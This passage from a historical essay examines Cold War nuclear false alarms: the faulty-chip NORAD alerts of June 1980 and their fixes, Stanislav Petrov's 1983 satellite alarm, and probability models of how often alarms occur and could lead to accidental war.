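The day after the alarm, nobody could yet tell Carter what had caused it. In *Missile Warning Incident*, a memorandum answering two questions from the president, Brzezinski (1980) reported that the two computer systems involved were connected, but that the connection had apparently not caused the trouble. He added that the "mysteries in this incident", along with earlier ones, had disturbed the Pentagon enough for William Perry to lead a panel of experts in a review of the whole system. Meanwhile, under an arrangement called Voice Tell,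 the command posts kept a secure telephone line open at all times so that officers could quickly tell each other to ignore a false display.

NORAD analyzed its data recordings and installed what Budura called a "software trap", a program change meant to recognize the error and stop it from going out. It then returned its computers to their 3 June configuration. Hart and Goldwater explained that NORAD hoped the error would recur, which would help it isolate the faulty equipment.

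Another false alarm came on the afternoon of 6 June. SAC's display showed 2,000 land-based missiles, and within seconds the NMCC showed 6 and its alternate showed 2,020. The trap had not stopped the messages. The official accounts do not explain why, but the location of the fault suggests a reason. The bad chip was on the board that messages reached after leaving the minicomputer. If the trap inspected messages before they reached that board, it would have found only zeros.

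Hart and Goldwater put the first false display at 3:38 p.m. Budura recorded it at 19:49, which would be 3:49 p.m. in Washington if he was using Greenwich time. The sequence after that is clearer:

- Two minutes after the first display, SAC sent its crews to start their engines again, and the NMCC convened a Missile Display Conference.
- Ninety seconds later NORAD formally stated that there was no attack, and the conference ended within another minute.
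- The false readings continued for ten more minutes while technicians looked for the source.
- SAC ended its alert 17 minutes after the first display.

This time the alarm went no higher than the lowest-level conference. Only the General Accounting Office lists 6 June among the Threat Assessment Conferences, and it was almost certainly mistaken. Odom wrote in a White House note that afternoon that the alarm had stayed below that level, and the president's aircraft did not move. Hart and Goldwater counted four such conferences in 1979 and 1980, none of them on 6 June.

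SAC's response on 6 June is harder to defend than its response on 3 June. Everyone concerned knew that the system had sent false warnings three days earlier, and at least NORAD knew that it was trying to reproduce the fault. Yet SAC started engines in response to the display, and stood down only 13 minutes after the conference had ended. Podvig thinks SAC was waiting for the last false readings to stop.

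NORAD had also run its experiment on equipment that was still connected to the other command posts, although an experiment on live equipment had caused the alarm in November. Its separate test facility would not open for almost four months. NORAD may have had to test the original machine, because an intermittent fault might never appear in a copy, but it could first have switched the outgoing warnings to its backup computer, as it did after the alarm.

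The backup used completely different hardware and software and avoided the suspect minicomputer. Brown warned Carter in the Department of Defense memorandum of 7 June that the switch would deprive NORAD of some of the displays it used to assess an attack in detail. He also wrote that the alarms had further weakened his confidence in the computers, and that he did not want repeated false alarms to cause people to ignore a real one.

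### How sure were the investigators about the chip?

All three alarms had occurred with the same computer configuration. Investigators had traced them to the same multiplexer by 7 June but took longer to find the faulty part. A task force of outside computer experts, led by Bob Evans, reviewed the system at NORAD on 11 and 12 June. On 17 June the Pentagon announced that NORAD had "high confidence" that the cause was a failed integrated circuit on the board between the minicomputer and the line. The outside experts agreed that this was highly probable. Newspapers soon reported that the chip cost 46 cents.

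But Brown told Carter in July that NORAD had been unable to make the suspect circuit repeat the error in tests. The National Security Archive found that Carter had put an exclamation mark beside that sentence. The Senate report says NORAD reproduced the mistake on 6 June, which is consistent with Brown's account because the complete system failed again that day, whereas the later tests were of the suspect circuit.

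Investigators also found silver tarnish on the chip's pins, which could have caused an intermittent connection. Texas Instruments, Hauser Labs in Boulder, the Air Force Academy's chemists and Ford Aerospace each examined the tarnish and ruled it out as the cause, according to the appendix to Hart and Goldwater. Ford Aerospace, working with NORAD's engineers, still concluded that the 74175 chip had caused the June alarms, though why the chip failed is less clear.

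Testifying to Congress in May 1981, Richard DeLauer, the Pentagon's new head of research and engineering, insisted that a failed chip had caused the incidents and that the computer had nothing to do with them. The hearing record, the House Committee on Government Operations' *Failures of the North American Air Defense Command's (NORAD) Attack Warning Systems* (1981), describes him holding up a duplicate of the circuit board with "the culprit" marked on it. The General Accounting Office, reporting the same month, put more of the blame on insufficient software checks on outgoing messages.

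The diagnosis is much better than the one for November 1979, when the review board never worked out how the test data had escaped. Engineers traced the 1980 fault to one board and one probable part, which they could replace. DeLauer's explanation is still too narrow, because a new chip would have ended this series of alarms but left the system just as vulnerable to the next bad component in the same position. The Pentagon recognized this in its June announcement, which promised better error detection as well as a new chip.

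### The repairs

The most important and simplest repair was to stop testing the lines with blank attack warnings. NORAD instead sent messages that reported only the condition of the communications system. A fault could still garble these messages, but they no longer contained a missile count that it could corrupt.

Engineers added parity and cyclic redundancy checks to real warnings, covering the whole path from sender to receiver. New programs also tracked each message as it was prepared and compared the output with the input. Bolt, Beranek and Newman, a consulting firm with long experience of computer networks, helped design the cyclic check and verify that it worked. These measures addressed the gap that the June software trap had apparently left.

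NORAD also added a display of everything it sent to the other posts, and an alarm that sounded in its own command post whenever it transmitted a real warning message. A new rule required the approval of NORAD's commander in chief for every outgoing warning. If these measures had been in place on 3 June, officers at Cheyenne Mountain could have seen the 200 missiles on SAC's screen when SAC did, and known that they had not authorized the message.

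The search also turned up unrelated defects. Air Force technicians checked more than 400 circuits and over 3,000 wires and corrected wiring errors, while other engineers rewired part of the power distribution system. In October a team of industry experts concluded unanimously that the 427M could safely return to full operation, and Brown approved this on 6 November 1980. Six months later, DeLauer told the House Committee on Government Operations that the system had run without a flaw since. Six months was a short trial for faults that might appear a few times a year. In September 1985 the General Accounting Office (GAO) testified that NORAD had addressed the known causes of false events but that the events had not stopped.

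The remaining repair concerned SAC's bombers. Until June 1980, the duty officer had instructions to alert the crews on any indication of a missile attack, even one that looked wrong. Brown (1980) defended this to Carter in *False Missile Alerts*, a memorandum of 13 June. SAC had kept some nuclear-armed bombers in the air at all times in the 1950s and 1960s, but now they all waited on the ground. Brown thought this made it necessary to raise their alert status at every warning, however unlikely.

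The military was already changing the procedure. On the same day, the Joint Staff's director of operations held a conference call with the command directors at SAC, the alternate NMCC and several other commands to make sure everyone understood new interim rules for missile warnings. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alerts* (1980), a progress report declassified in January 2025, describes the call, but the rules are still blacked out. Other documents give their general content. Under most conditions, SAC's duty officer now had to compare NORAD's warning with data directly from the sensors before alerting the crews. Budura described the condition for alerting them as either a report from NORAD that it had enough confidence in its system, or direct data from the satellites or the PAVE PAWS radars.

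This would probably have kept the engines off on both days in June, because SAC's direct displays were clear each time. It also used up very little warning time, since the officer already had both displays in front of him.

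## What did the Soviet satellites report on 26 September 1983?

Shortly after midnight in Moscow on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's early-warning satellite system, Oko ("eye"), reported that the United States had launched a missile. Within minutes it reported four more. The satellite system was the source of the error, and the duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had little to check it against. During the American alarms of 1979 and 1980, the satellites and radars had worked properly, so officers could use them to show that the computers were wrong.

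Historians also have less evidence to work with. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, found almost no documents on Soviet accidents and relied on memoirs, semi-official histories and interviews. Yuri Votintsev, the retired general who had commanded Soviet missile and space defenses, described the alarm in a memoir published in 1993. Petrov gave his best-known interviews 15 years or more after the event, and they differ on some details.

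### How Oko watched for missiles

Oko's satellites watched the edge of the Earth, whereas American warning satellites stayed above the equator and looked down on it. *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) describes their long elliptical orbits, which rose from about 600 to about 39,700 kilometers above the ground and took just under 12 hours. Once a day each Oko satellite reached its highest point over northern Europe, where it saw the American missile fields close to the edge of the visible Earth. It could watch them for about six hours, so continuous coverage required at least four satellites. The design called for nine, and seven were working in September 1983.

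Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) explained in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that, with this grazing view, a rising missile would soon appear against black space, where its hot exhaust would stand out, rather than against sunlit clouds or snow.

They think the designers also filtered the light. Water vapor and carbon dioxide in rocket exhaust radiate strongly at infrared wavelengths of about 2.7 and 4.3 micrometers. The same gases in the cold atmosphere absorb those wavelengths, so sunlight reflected from low clouds near the edge of the Earth loses most of its strength as it crosses a long, slanting stretch of air to the satellite. But the air also hides the missile until it has climbed at least 10 to 15 kilometers. Oko therefore gave up roughly the first minute of warning in return for fewer false alarms.

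Technical limits also led the Soviet Union to choose this arrangement. It lacked sensors that could pick out a missile against the Earth's surface. A satellite fixed above the United States would have been out of sight of every ground station on Soviet territory, and the early satellites wore out so quickly that putting them into a higher, more expensive orbit made little sense.

The satellites sent their images straight to Serpukhov-15, a secret control center about 70 kilometers southwest of Moscow, where a computer assessed whether a bright spot was a missile. Oko's designers were proud that a machine did this. But each satellite also carried several smaller telescopes, which gave operators an auxiliary wide view in visible and infrared light. The operators' ability to look at these pictures themselves turned out to be important.

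### How sunlight could look like a launch

The usual explanation of the alarm is that sunlight reflected off clouds. The detailed version is not a published Soviet finding. Forden and colleagues reconstructed it from the satellite's orbit and the physics of infrared light, and called it a "guess". It runs as follows:

1. The satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was approaching the top of its orbit. Northern Europe, below it, was dark, and the United States was in daylight.
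2. Because it was near the autumn equinox, the sun, the American missile fields and the satellite came into line. A line drawn from the satellite to Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, and on into space, would have reached the sun.
3. Scattered clouds lay high above Malmstrom. Little of the absorbing atmosphere was above them, so sunlight that they reflected toward the satellite stayed strong.
4. Clouds normally scatter sunlight in every direction. In this alignment they acted more like mirrors, and sent many times more light toward the satellite than usual.
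5. The infrared sensor picked up a bright point where a missile's exhaust would have appeared, and the computer reported a launch. As other clouds caught the light, it reported more.

The grazing view was supposed to suppress reflected sunlight, and in this rare geometry it did the opposite.

The clouds are an assumption, and the time of day does not fit the reconstruction perfectly. Shortly after midnight in Moscow, it was early afternoon in Montana, and the sun was about 40 degrees above the horizon. The satellite would have been no more than about 12 degrees above the horizon. A level mirror could not have reflected sunlight to the satellite at those angles, so either the reflecting surfaces tilted somewhat toward the satellite or the alignment was looser than the reconstruction implies.

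There is better evidence that the effect itself is real. *SBIRS* (2008), an Arms Control Wonk article by Geoffrey Forden, the first of the three analysts, discusses an image that an American warning satellite took in November 2006. In the image, clouds near the edge of the Earth shone brightly because the sun, the clouds and the satellite were almost in line. The image exaggerated the brightness because it combined several minutes of observations, but Forden thought that if a storm front crossed such a scene, one thundercloud after another could light up and produce a false alarm.

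According to Votintsev's memoir, as Podvig reports it, a high-level Soviet commission found that Oko's software had processed the signal incorrectly in difficult lighting conditions. This finding is compatible with the cloud explanation, since the clouds would account for the light and the software error would explain why the system classified it as a group of missiles.

### What Petrov saw and what he checked

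The alarm came at a tense time. On 1 September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner that strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people aboard. NATO was preparing to put Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, thought could reach Soviet territory in about six minutes, and the KGB had been looking for signs of a Western first strike since 1981. A National Security Archive (2018) collection of Soviet and American records also describes a mock bombing run that American naval aircraft had made that spring over a Soviet-held island in the Pacific. Two days after the alarm, Andropov publicly called American policy a serious threat to peace. NATO's Able Archer exercise, the best-known episode of that autumn, did not take place until November. Soviet officers later differed about how close war had seemed. Andrian Danilevich, a senior military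 strategist, recalled "frightening situations" in 1983 but said that the General Staff never sensed an immediate threat of attack.

Petrov was not normally a duty officer. *Nuclear War* (Libak, 2004), a Danish newspaper article based on an interview with him, gives the fullest version of his story. He was deputy head of an analysis department and was standing in for a friend that night, although he had written the technical staff's instructions himself.

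Petrov was sitting behind a glass wall above the operations room when a siren went off and a red button marked "Start" began to flash. On a large electronic map of the United States, a light was blinking at a missile base. He remembered the base being on the east coast. He also said the computer reported Minuteman missiles, and if it did, the base cannot have been there, because all Minuteman silos were far inland. He thought first that the missile would arrive in 40 minutes, and then that a single missile did not mean nuclear war.

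The system then reported more launches, bringing the total to five. Once it had counted several missiles, the computer raised its warning to "missile attack". Petrov's staff turned to look at him, and he shouted at them to be quiet. "My team was close to panic," he recalled in an Associated Press interview, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Russian who 'saved the world' recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015).

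The crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong. The South China Morning Post's *No Hollywood ending for the man who saved the world*, another article based on an interview with Petrov, reports that more than 30 computer checks confirmed the attack. These checks probably showed only that the system was handling its data as its programmers had intended. If the programmers had not allowed for this kind of reflected sunlight, the computer could pass every check and still classify it as a missile.

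The visual check was more useful. Petrov had watched many American test launches on the center's monitors and knew that a rocket appeared as a bright funnel that grew longer and then disappeared behind the curve of the Earth. The operators saw no such funnel that night. Libak writes that the radar had failed to send visual confirmation, but the pictures came from the satellites, so they were not fully independent of the alarm. They still let the crew examine the scene without relying on the computer's interpretation.

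Soviet radars could not have confirmed or ruled out the satellite alarm in the time Petrov had. Later accounts often add that the radars detected nothing, and Washington Monthly's *Russia's Antiquated Nuclear Warning System Jeopardizes Us All* (2022), retelling an interview by the *Washington Post* reporter David Hoffman, gives this as one of Petrov's two main reasons for doubt. It would have been a poor reason in the first few minutes, because the ground radars could give at most about 15 minutes' warning of a missile that took around half an hour to arrive. By his own accounts, Petrov decided within three to five minutes, before a real Minuteman would have risen into the radars' view. The Soviet Union had also built radars meant to detect launches on American territory by bouncing signals off the upper atmosphere, but Podvig found that they had never worked well enough to matter.

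Petrov relied on his judgment. He had learned to expect any American attack to be massive, and he told Hoffman that "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles." He also thought that the Americans, who had no national missile defense, would not provoke retaliation that would kill at least half their population. And he did not fully trust Oko because it was new.

He also told Libak that just before midnight he had noticed on the monitor that the line between day and night divided the United States down the middle. He thought the sudden change from light to dark might have upset the satellite's calculations. But it was afternoon across the whole American mainland then, so he must have misremembered where the line was. Forden and colleagues put it across the North Pole, where the satellite could also have seen it.

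Even so, he was not certain. He put the odds at 50-50 and spoke of "a funny feeling in my gut". In a film about him, he does not want to be responsible for a nuclear war, but he told the Associated Press that he had no time to think about that and was only trying to decide how reliable the computer's information was.

Petrov's best-known argument, that five missiles were too few for a real attack, was sensible but relied on luck. If Forden and colleagues are right about the clouds, the number of missiles reported depended on how many clouds happened to catch the sun. In *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, Forden considers what might have happened if the same glint had produced hundreds of apparent launches. Petrov would then have seen the kind of attack he had been told to expect, and his only reasons to doubt it would have been the missing funnels and his distrust of a new system.

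### Did he keep the alarm from Moscow?

In the popular story, Petrov prevents a war by disobeying orders and not reporting the alarm. Forden writes that he refused to pass the alert to his superiors, and the Arms Control Association writes that he refused to pass it to Moscow. The BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* calls his decision not to report the launches a dereliction of duty.

Petrov's own accounts differ. He told Libak that the duty officer at the next command post, about 100 kilometers away, had received the alarm automatically. When Petrov picked up the direct line and stammered that this was insane, the officer answered, "I can see it; take it easy; do your job." Petrov later reported a false alarm by telephone. In the other interviews, too, he says he told his superiors the attack was false.

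Some of the confusion probably comes from the word "report". Petrov told the BBC that nobody would have objected if he had sent his report up the chain of command. He seems to have meant a report confirming the attack. He withheld that report and instead told his superiors that the alarm was false.

It is less certain how far the automatic alarm traveled. Serpukhov-15 reported to the command post of the early-warning army, which reported to the Air Defense Forces, which reported to the General Staff. In 2000 Forden and colleagues thought the warnings might have gone automatically to the General Staff. Podvig wrote in 2002 that the system had "almost generated a serious false alarm", but his view has since changed. In a 2025 paper that draws on Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* (2009) and Hoffman's 2006 interview with Petrov, he wrote that the alarm went automatically to the early-warning army,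 and apparently on through the whole chain to the General Staff's central command post. Petrov's assessment then followed it through the same chain.

The first of these steps is well supported, because Petrov described hearing his superior confirm it. The rest is a reasonable inference from how the system normally worked. Alarms reached the General Staff fairly regularly, according to a semi-official Russian history that Podvig cites.

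If this is right, Petrov could not have hidden the alarm from Moscow. He could only tell his superiors what he thought of it. That still took courage, since he was guessing that the computer was wrong and could not know how they would react.

People disagree about how much depended on Petrov. Bruce Blair, the former launch officer, told the South China Morning Post that this was "the closest we've come to accidental nuclear war". Podvig thinks Petrov's report helped, but that officers higher up would probably have recognized the alarm as false without it. He found no evidence that they were preparing to treat it as a real attack. Much of the disagreement is about whether Moscow would ever have fired on a satellite warning alone. However, there is little evidence of what the higher command posts would have done if the officer in charge of the satellites had told them the launches were real.

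### A reprimand and a second viewing angle

Dmitri Ustinov, the defense minister, ordered an investigation. Petrov told Libak that the commander of the missile defense forces came to the center the next morning and promised to recommend him for a medal. Petrov never received one. The investigating commission questioned him for many hours and reprimanded him for not filling in the logbook during the alarm. By his account, he had a telephone in one hand and an intercom in the other at the time.

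Petrov believed that the investigators wanted a scapegoat. Rewarding him would have meant admitting that the equipment was flawed, he told the South China Morning Post, "and nobody wanted to do that". He may have been right about the reward, but the commission did not simply blame him, since it reportedly traced the alarm to the software. According to the semi-official history, Ustinov also had a "stern conversation" with the system's chief designer. Officials more likely admitted the fault in private and saw no reason to publicize it by decorating the man who had noticed it.

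Later writers have described his punishment as more severe. Forden wrote in 2008 that he was court-martialed, which Petrov's own accounts do not support. *Cold War Hero to Visit the United States*, a notice on a website that honors him, says that the incident ruined his career. Petrov told Libak that he left the service in 1984 because his wife had a brain tumor and needed more care than his job allowed. He then worked for a couple of years at Kometa, the institute that had designed Oko, which would probably not have hired an officer in serious disgrace.

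Forden and colleagues write that engineers later changed Oko's hardware and software to filter out such reflections. The Soviet Union also added a second viewing angle by launching Cosmos 1546 in March 1984. By May the satellite was above the Atlantic in a geostationary orbit, fixed relative to the ground. It was the same model as the others and also looked at the edge of the Earth, so sunlight could cause false alarms there too. But it viewed the missile fields from another direction, so a reflection that affected one satellite would be very unlikely to affect the other at the same moment.

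The original design already included some protection. Several Oko satellites were supposed to watch the missile fields at once, partly so that sunlight and reflections could not blind all of them together and cause the system to miss a missile. The 1983 alarm showed that reflections could also be mistaken for a missile. Satellites following one another through the same part of the sky offered less protection than two in quite different places.

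Forden and colleagues take the 1984 launch as support for their reconstruction, but the support is fairly weak. Podvig's history shows that the Soviet Union had registered this orbital position with the International Telecommunication Union in 1981 and had at first expected to start using it in 1982. The alarm may only have sped up an existing plan. The new satellite was also useful as a backup, because the system's other satellites kept failing.

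### An unreliable system

Of the first 13 Oko satellites, launched between 1972 and 1979, only seven worked for more than 100 days. Each carried an explosive charge to destroy it if it lost contact with the ground, and 11 of the first 31 satellites blew up this way before engineers removed the charges in 1983. The military accepted the system for limited service in 1978, when it never had more than two working satellites at once, and for full service in 1982. The satellites were little more reliable by 1983. Of the two launched in the months before Petrov's alarm, one lasted less than four months and the other never reached its working orbit.

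The radars also produced false alarms. On 13 January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran the operational computer in training mode to demonstrate his equipment to a visiting Communist Party official, without telling his superiors. The training data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm went to every higher command center, including the General Staff's. The early-warning army cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land. In March 1979 operators used the track of an American missile for calibration, and the system processed it as real. Both episodes closely resemble the NORAD alarm of November 1979, and neither led the Soviet command to begin its retaliation procedure.

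This record can make it hard to tell one alarm from another. The semi-official history dates the satellite alarm to July 1983, not September. This is probably a mistake, since Petrov and most later writers agree on September, but the history could also be describing a different incident.

The system's poor reputation probably helped Petrov. Podvig argues that Soviet operators knew how unreliable their equipment was and interpreted its warnings accordingly, and that this helped reduce the danger. But a crew that expected false alarms might also have dismissed a small real attack.

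## How common were false alarms, and could engineering make them harmless?

Officers at NORAD also dealt with doubtful warnings often. Hart and Goldwater found that in 1979 NORAD held 1,544 routine Missile Display Conferences, the lowest level of warning call, and another 78 about possible threats to North America. In the first six months of 1980 it held 2,159 routine calls and 69 about possible threats. Over those 18 months, warnings led to a Threat Assessment Conference four times and never to a Missile Attack Conference, the level that would have included the president.

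Few of the routine calls were false alarms in any useful sense. NORAD held them when a sensor had detected something neither threatening nor ambiguous, or when technicians had moved or reconfigured a sensor and might get strange readings from it. The 78 calls in 1979 and the 69 in early 1980 are closer to what most people would call false alarms. On average, about every five days in 1979 and every two or three days in early 1980, officers had to consider whether missiles might be coming.

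Marsh (1985), in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, published NORAD's figures for a longer period:

| Year | Routine display conferences | Display conferences on possible threats | Threat Assessment Conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
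| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

Depending on the definition, these seven years had almost 19,000 false alarms, or about 1,000, or six.

Calls about possible threats rose almost sixfold. Marsh attributed the rise to new, more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests, and a change in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's criteria for holding a conference. The change in criteria makes the counts a poor measure of danger, because it can raise them even when the threat has not increased.

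The zeros after 1980 are also ambiguous. NORAD's repairs might have worked, but Marsh reported that the procedure had changed too. If the sensor site did not confirm a warning, NORAD's commander would now probably look for a fault instead of calling a Threat Assessment Conference. The same bad data might therefore have counted as a serious alarm in 1980 but not in 1983.

### Real objects and invented attacks

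Two of the four Threat Assessment Conferences in 1979 and 1980 began after sensors detected real objects. On 3 October 1979 the radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, picked up the old rocket body that led to Odom's early-morning telephone call, and the system wrongly classified it as a missile.

The four missiles that Soviet forces fired from the Kuril Islands on 15 March 1980 were real as well. Early in a missile's flight, its direction and speed are consistent with a range of possible impact points, which warning officers called a threat fan. For one of the four missiles, according to the General Accounting Office, the projected impact appeared to be in the United States. (The auditors also blamed the Mount Hebo radar for this alarm, apparently confusing it with the one in October.)

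The conferences of 9 November 1979 and 3 June 1980 were called because NORAD's computers showed attacks that were not happening. Equipment errors, which NORAD put at two or three a year, were a tiny share of the doubtful warnings but caused half of the serious alarms. One reason may be that a misread object usually looks like a single missile, while a computer error can easily show hundreds.

False alarms generated by a computer need a different remedy from those caused by a sensor misidentifying a real object. When a computer generates a false warning, officers can expose the error by checking the sensor data directly, because it shows no attack. SAC adopted a rule in June 1980 requiring this check before alerting bomber crews. The rule would not necessarily help if a PAVE PAWS radar mistook a falling rocket body for a missile, because the direct feed would carry the same false report.

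Better computers could have helped identify some misread objects. NORAD's Space Center kept track of more than 4,000 objects in orbit, and officers consulted it to check whether a radar had detected one of them. NORAD had planned to track them all with highly accurate methods. The General Accounting Office found that NORAD's computers were too limited for this, so NORAD used less accurate methods for most of them. The auditors did not connect this shortcoming with the October alarm. Even with a good catalogue, it is hard to predict exactly where an object will be in its last orbits, when the atmosphere is slowing it down.

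The Soviet alarm of September 1983 also belongs with the misread objects, if sunlight on clouds caused it. Alarms of this type continued after the Cold War. A Russian military exercise set off a warning of an incoming ballistic missile at Ramstein Air Base in Germany, according to *Nuclear False Alarms*, an article by Global Zero, a group that campaigns against nuclear weapons. The base canceled the alarm once it was clear that the launches were part of a planned exercise.

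### Why not make the sensors less sensitive?

A warning system can report an attack that is not happening or miss a real one. Designers of any single sensor have to trade one error against the other, as they did with NORAD's infrared satellites. Hart and Goldwater called the search for the right balance "a continuing problem".

Marsh went further and argued that reducing one type of error always increases the other. That is true when only a sensor's threshold changes, but a better sensor can reduce both. So can a combination of sensors, depending on how many have to agree.

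Suppose, with invented numbers, that each sensor detects 95 percent of real attacks and responds to one harmless event in 1,000. If the system raises an alarm only when two sensors agree, it will respond to one harmless event in a million but detect only about 90 percent of attacks. If either sensor alone can trigger the alarm, the system will detect 99.75 percent of attacks, but false alarms will roughly double. A system that requires any two of three sensors to agree does better than a single sensor on both counts, detecting more than 99 percent of attacks and responding to about three harmless events in a million.

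These figures all assume that the sensors make their mistakes independently and that somebody knows how often each sensor would miss an attack. NORAD could count its false alarms, but it couldn't measure how often it would miss an attack, because no country had ever launched a nuclear missile attack. Engineers could learn something from missile tests and simulations, but a real attacker might also jam or destroy sensors. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a paper on automation in nuclear systems, describes the same shortage of real-world data as an obstacle to training today's warning systems.

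### How likely was an alarm to be real?

When attacks are extremely rare, almost every alarm is false, even if the sensors are very good. The following example shows why by comparing yearly rates. The 78 alarms a year are NORAD's count of possible threats for 1979, and every other number is invented.

Suppose a real attack happens once a century on average and the system always detects it. In 100 years there would be 7,800 false alarms and one real one, so the chance that a given alarm is real would be about one in 7,800.

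Now add a second, independent sensor, which also detects every real attack but agrees with only one false alarm in 1,000. Confirmed false alarms fall from 78 a year to 0.078, while real attacks still occur at a rate of 0.01 a year. The chance that a confirmed alarm is real is therefore:

0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.078) = about 11 percent

The second sensor has made the alarm almost 900 times more likely to be real, and it is still probably false.

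If tension during a crisis raises the rate of attack to one a year for as long as the crisis lasts, the same calculation instead gives 1 ÷ (1 + 0.078), or about 93 percent. The result changes only because an attack was more likely before the alarm went off; the sensors and their readings are the same.

A common-cause failure undoes most of the benefit of the second sensor. Suppose that, once a year, a single fault makes both sensors appear to show the same attack. That adds one confirmed false alarm a year to the 0.078:

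| Evidence | Chance the alarm is real, at one attack a century | Chance the alarm is real, at one attack a year |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | About 1 in 7,800 | About 1 in 79 |
| Two independent sensors agree | 11% | 93% |
| Two sensors agree, but one fault a year affects both | 0.9% | 48% |

Improving the second sensor would achieve very little when the two sensors share a fault. If it agreed with only one false alarm in 10,000, the 11 percent in the middle row would rise to 56 percent, but the 0.9 percent in the bottom row would rise only to about 1 percent, because nearly all the remaining false alarms would come from the shared fault. Engineers would achieve much more by finding that fault or sending the two sensors' data through separate equipment.

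The American system fell somewhere between the two lower rows, because the other command posts could check the satellites without NORAD's computers but needed those computers to check the radars that watched for land-based missiles.

Officers also had clues that this calculation leaves out, such as the number of missiles and the order in which the sensors responded. The one-in-7,800 figure is only a starting point, because it applies to an alarm about which nobody knows anything else.

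The crisis figure is more worrying because it depends on a guess about the other side's intentions. Suppose officers believe the likelihood of an attack has risen to one a year, but the true rate is still one a century. They will be 93 percent sure that a confirmed alarm is real when the chance is only 11 percent. They cannot detect this mistake from their sensors, because it lies in what they believed before the alarm.

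NORAD's procedures may have magnified this problem. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes an account by Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence about whether an attack was likely. By his account, any two of these were enough for NORAD to report high confidence that an attack was under way.

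This resembles requiring two of three sensors to agree, except that intelligence can suggest an attack is likely without showing that anyone has launched a missile. During a long crisis it might point toward an attack for weeks, and throughout that time a single false alarm from either the satellites or the radars would be enough for high confidence. Blair also found that, in a crisis, NORAD might count the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack, because saboteurs could have caused it. An ordinary breakdown could then have had the same effect as a false detection.

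Marsh described a stricter rule that required two different kinds of sensor for high confidence. The accounts may be compatible, since Marsh was writing about peacetime.

### How long before two sensors are wrong at once?

Several researchers have tried to estimate the probability of accidental war from the alarm statistics. Marsh compared a policy of launching on a warning from one kind of sensor, which she called "launch-on-warning", with a policy of launching only if two kinds agreed, which she called "launch-under-attack". Both launches would happen before any warhead landed, so both policies count as launch on warning in the usual, broader sense.

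From the six Threat Assessment Conferences, she estimated a rate of one serious false alarm a year. If the president was willing to act on a single kind of sensor, the average wait for an alarm that could start a war might be as short as a year. This was a lower limit, because the alarm would also have to last long enough and the president would have to decide to launch.

If the president required warnings from two kinds of sensor before launching, an accidental launch would need two separate false alarms to overlap. For land-based missiles, which take 30 minutes to arrive, Marsh allowed at least three minutes of overlap for carrying out a launch order, so the second false alarm would have to start within 27 minutes of the first. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the chance of this is about 27 in 525,600. At one alarm a year, the average wait would be 19,467 years. She concluded that the United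 States would "probably never" launch by accident under this policy.

This is a sound estimate of how often two unrelated false alarms would coincide, but it is of little use for a single fault that causes both. If such a fault occurred once a century, the average wait for two simultaneous false alarms would fall from more than 19,000 years to about 100.

Marsh's data also included two alarms, out of six, that came from NORAD's computers rather than from a sensor, in November 1979 and June 1980. She wrote that in all six cases the sensor site had shown no sign of a launch, but this cannot be right for October 1979, when the Mount Hebo radar itself reported one, or for March 1980, when there were four real launches.

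### Alarms that nobody resolves in time

An alarm is most dangerous if officers are still unsure about it when leaders have to decide whether to launch. Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, modelled the warning and launch sequence mathematically. Their results suggested that leaders would have almost no time to decide unless they adopted launch on warning, and the three researchers saw evidence that both superpowers expected to be forced into this in a serious crisis. Using NORAD's figures, they estimated about a 50 percent chance that a lengthy crisis would include a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack.

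A simplified model shows how ordinary numbers can lead to such an alarming result. It uses a formula from Barrett and colleagues, who assumed that the time needed to resolve an alarm follows an exponential distribution. Most alarms end quickly and a few last much longer. If the average alarm takes y minutes to resolve and leaders have w minutes to decide, the chance that an alarm is still unresolved at the deadline is:

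P(unresolved) = e^(−w/y)

Take a 30-day crisis and the 1980 rate of 149 possible threats a year, which gives about 12 alarms. Let the average alarm take 3.5 minutes to resolve, the central value that Barrett and colleagues took from the earlier studies. The results depend heavily on the decision time:

| Time to decide | Chance that one alarm is unresolved | Chance of at least one unresolved alarm in the crisis |
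|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 24% | 95% |
| 10 minutes | 6% | 50% |
| 20 minutes | 0.3% | 4% |

The 50 percent in the middle row matches Wallace and colleagues' estimate, but the example does not reconstruct their calculation. It shows that reaching 50 percent does not require assuming especially slow officers or an extraordinary number of alarms. Such an estimate is also sensitive to the alarm count. With ten minutes to decide, the 1977 count would give 18 percent and the 1983 count would give 70 percent, though part of that increase would come from the Joint Chiefs' new criteria for holding conferences.

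Marsh had already raised this objection to an earlier model by Crissey and Sennott. They had counted every conference about a possible threat as a false alarm, although NORAD resolved most of these by its usual procedures. She also objected that they treated retaliation as automatic once the time had run out, although a president would still have to order it and might well refuse to act on an unresolved warning.

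The exponential distribution is another weak point, since Barrett and colleagues acknowledged that they chose it for mathematical reasons and not because data supported it. With an average of 3.5 minutes, it implies that only about one alarm in 9,000 would last as long as that of 3 June 1980, which took 32 minutes from the first false display to the end of the conference. But NORAD held only about 1,000 calls on possible threats in seven years. This comparison is limited, however, because the model depends on when officers became sure enough not to recommend a launch. The length of the conference is a poor guide to that, as they had decided within minutes that the data were wrong.

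### Putting a number on the risk

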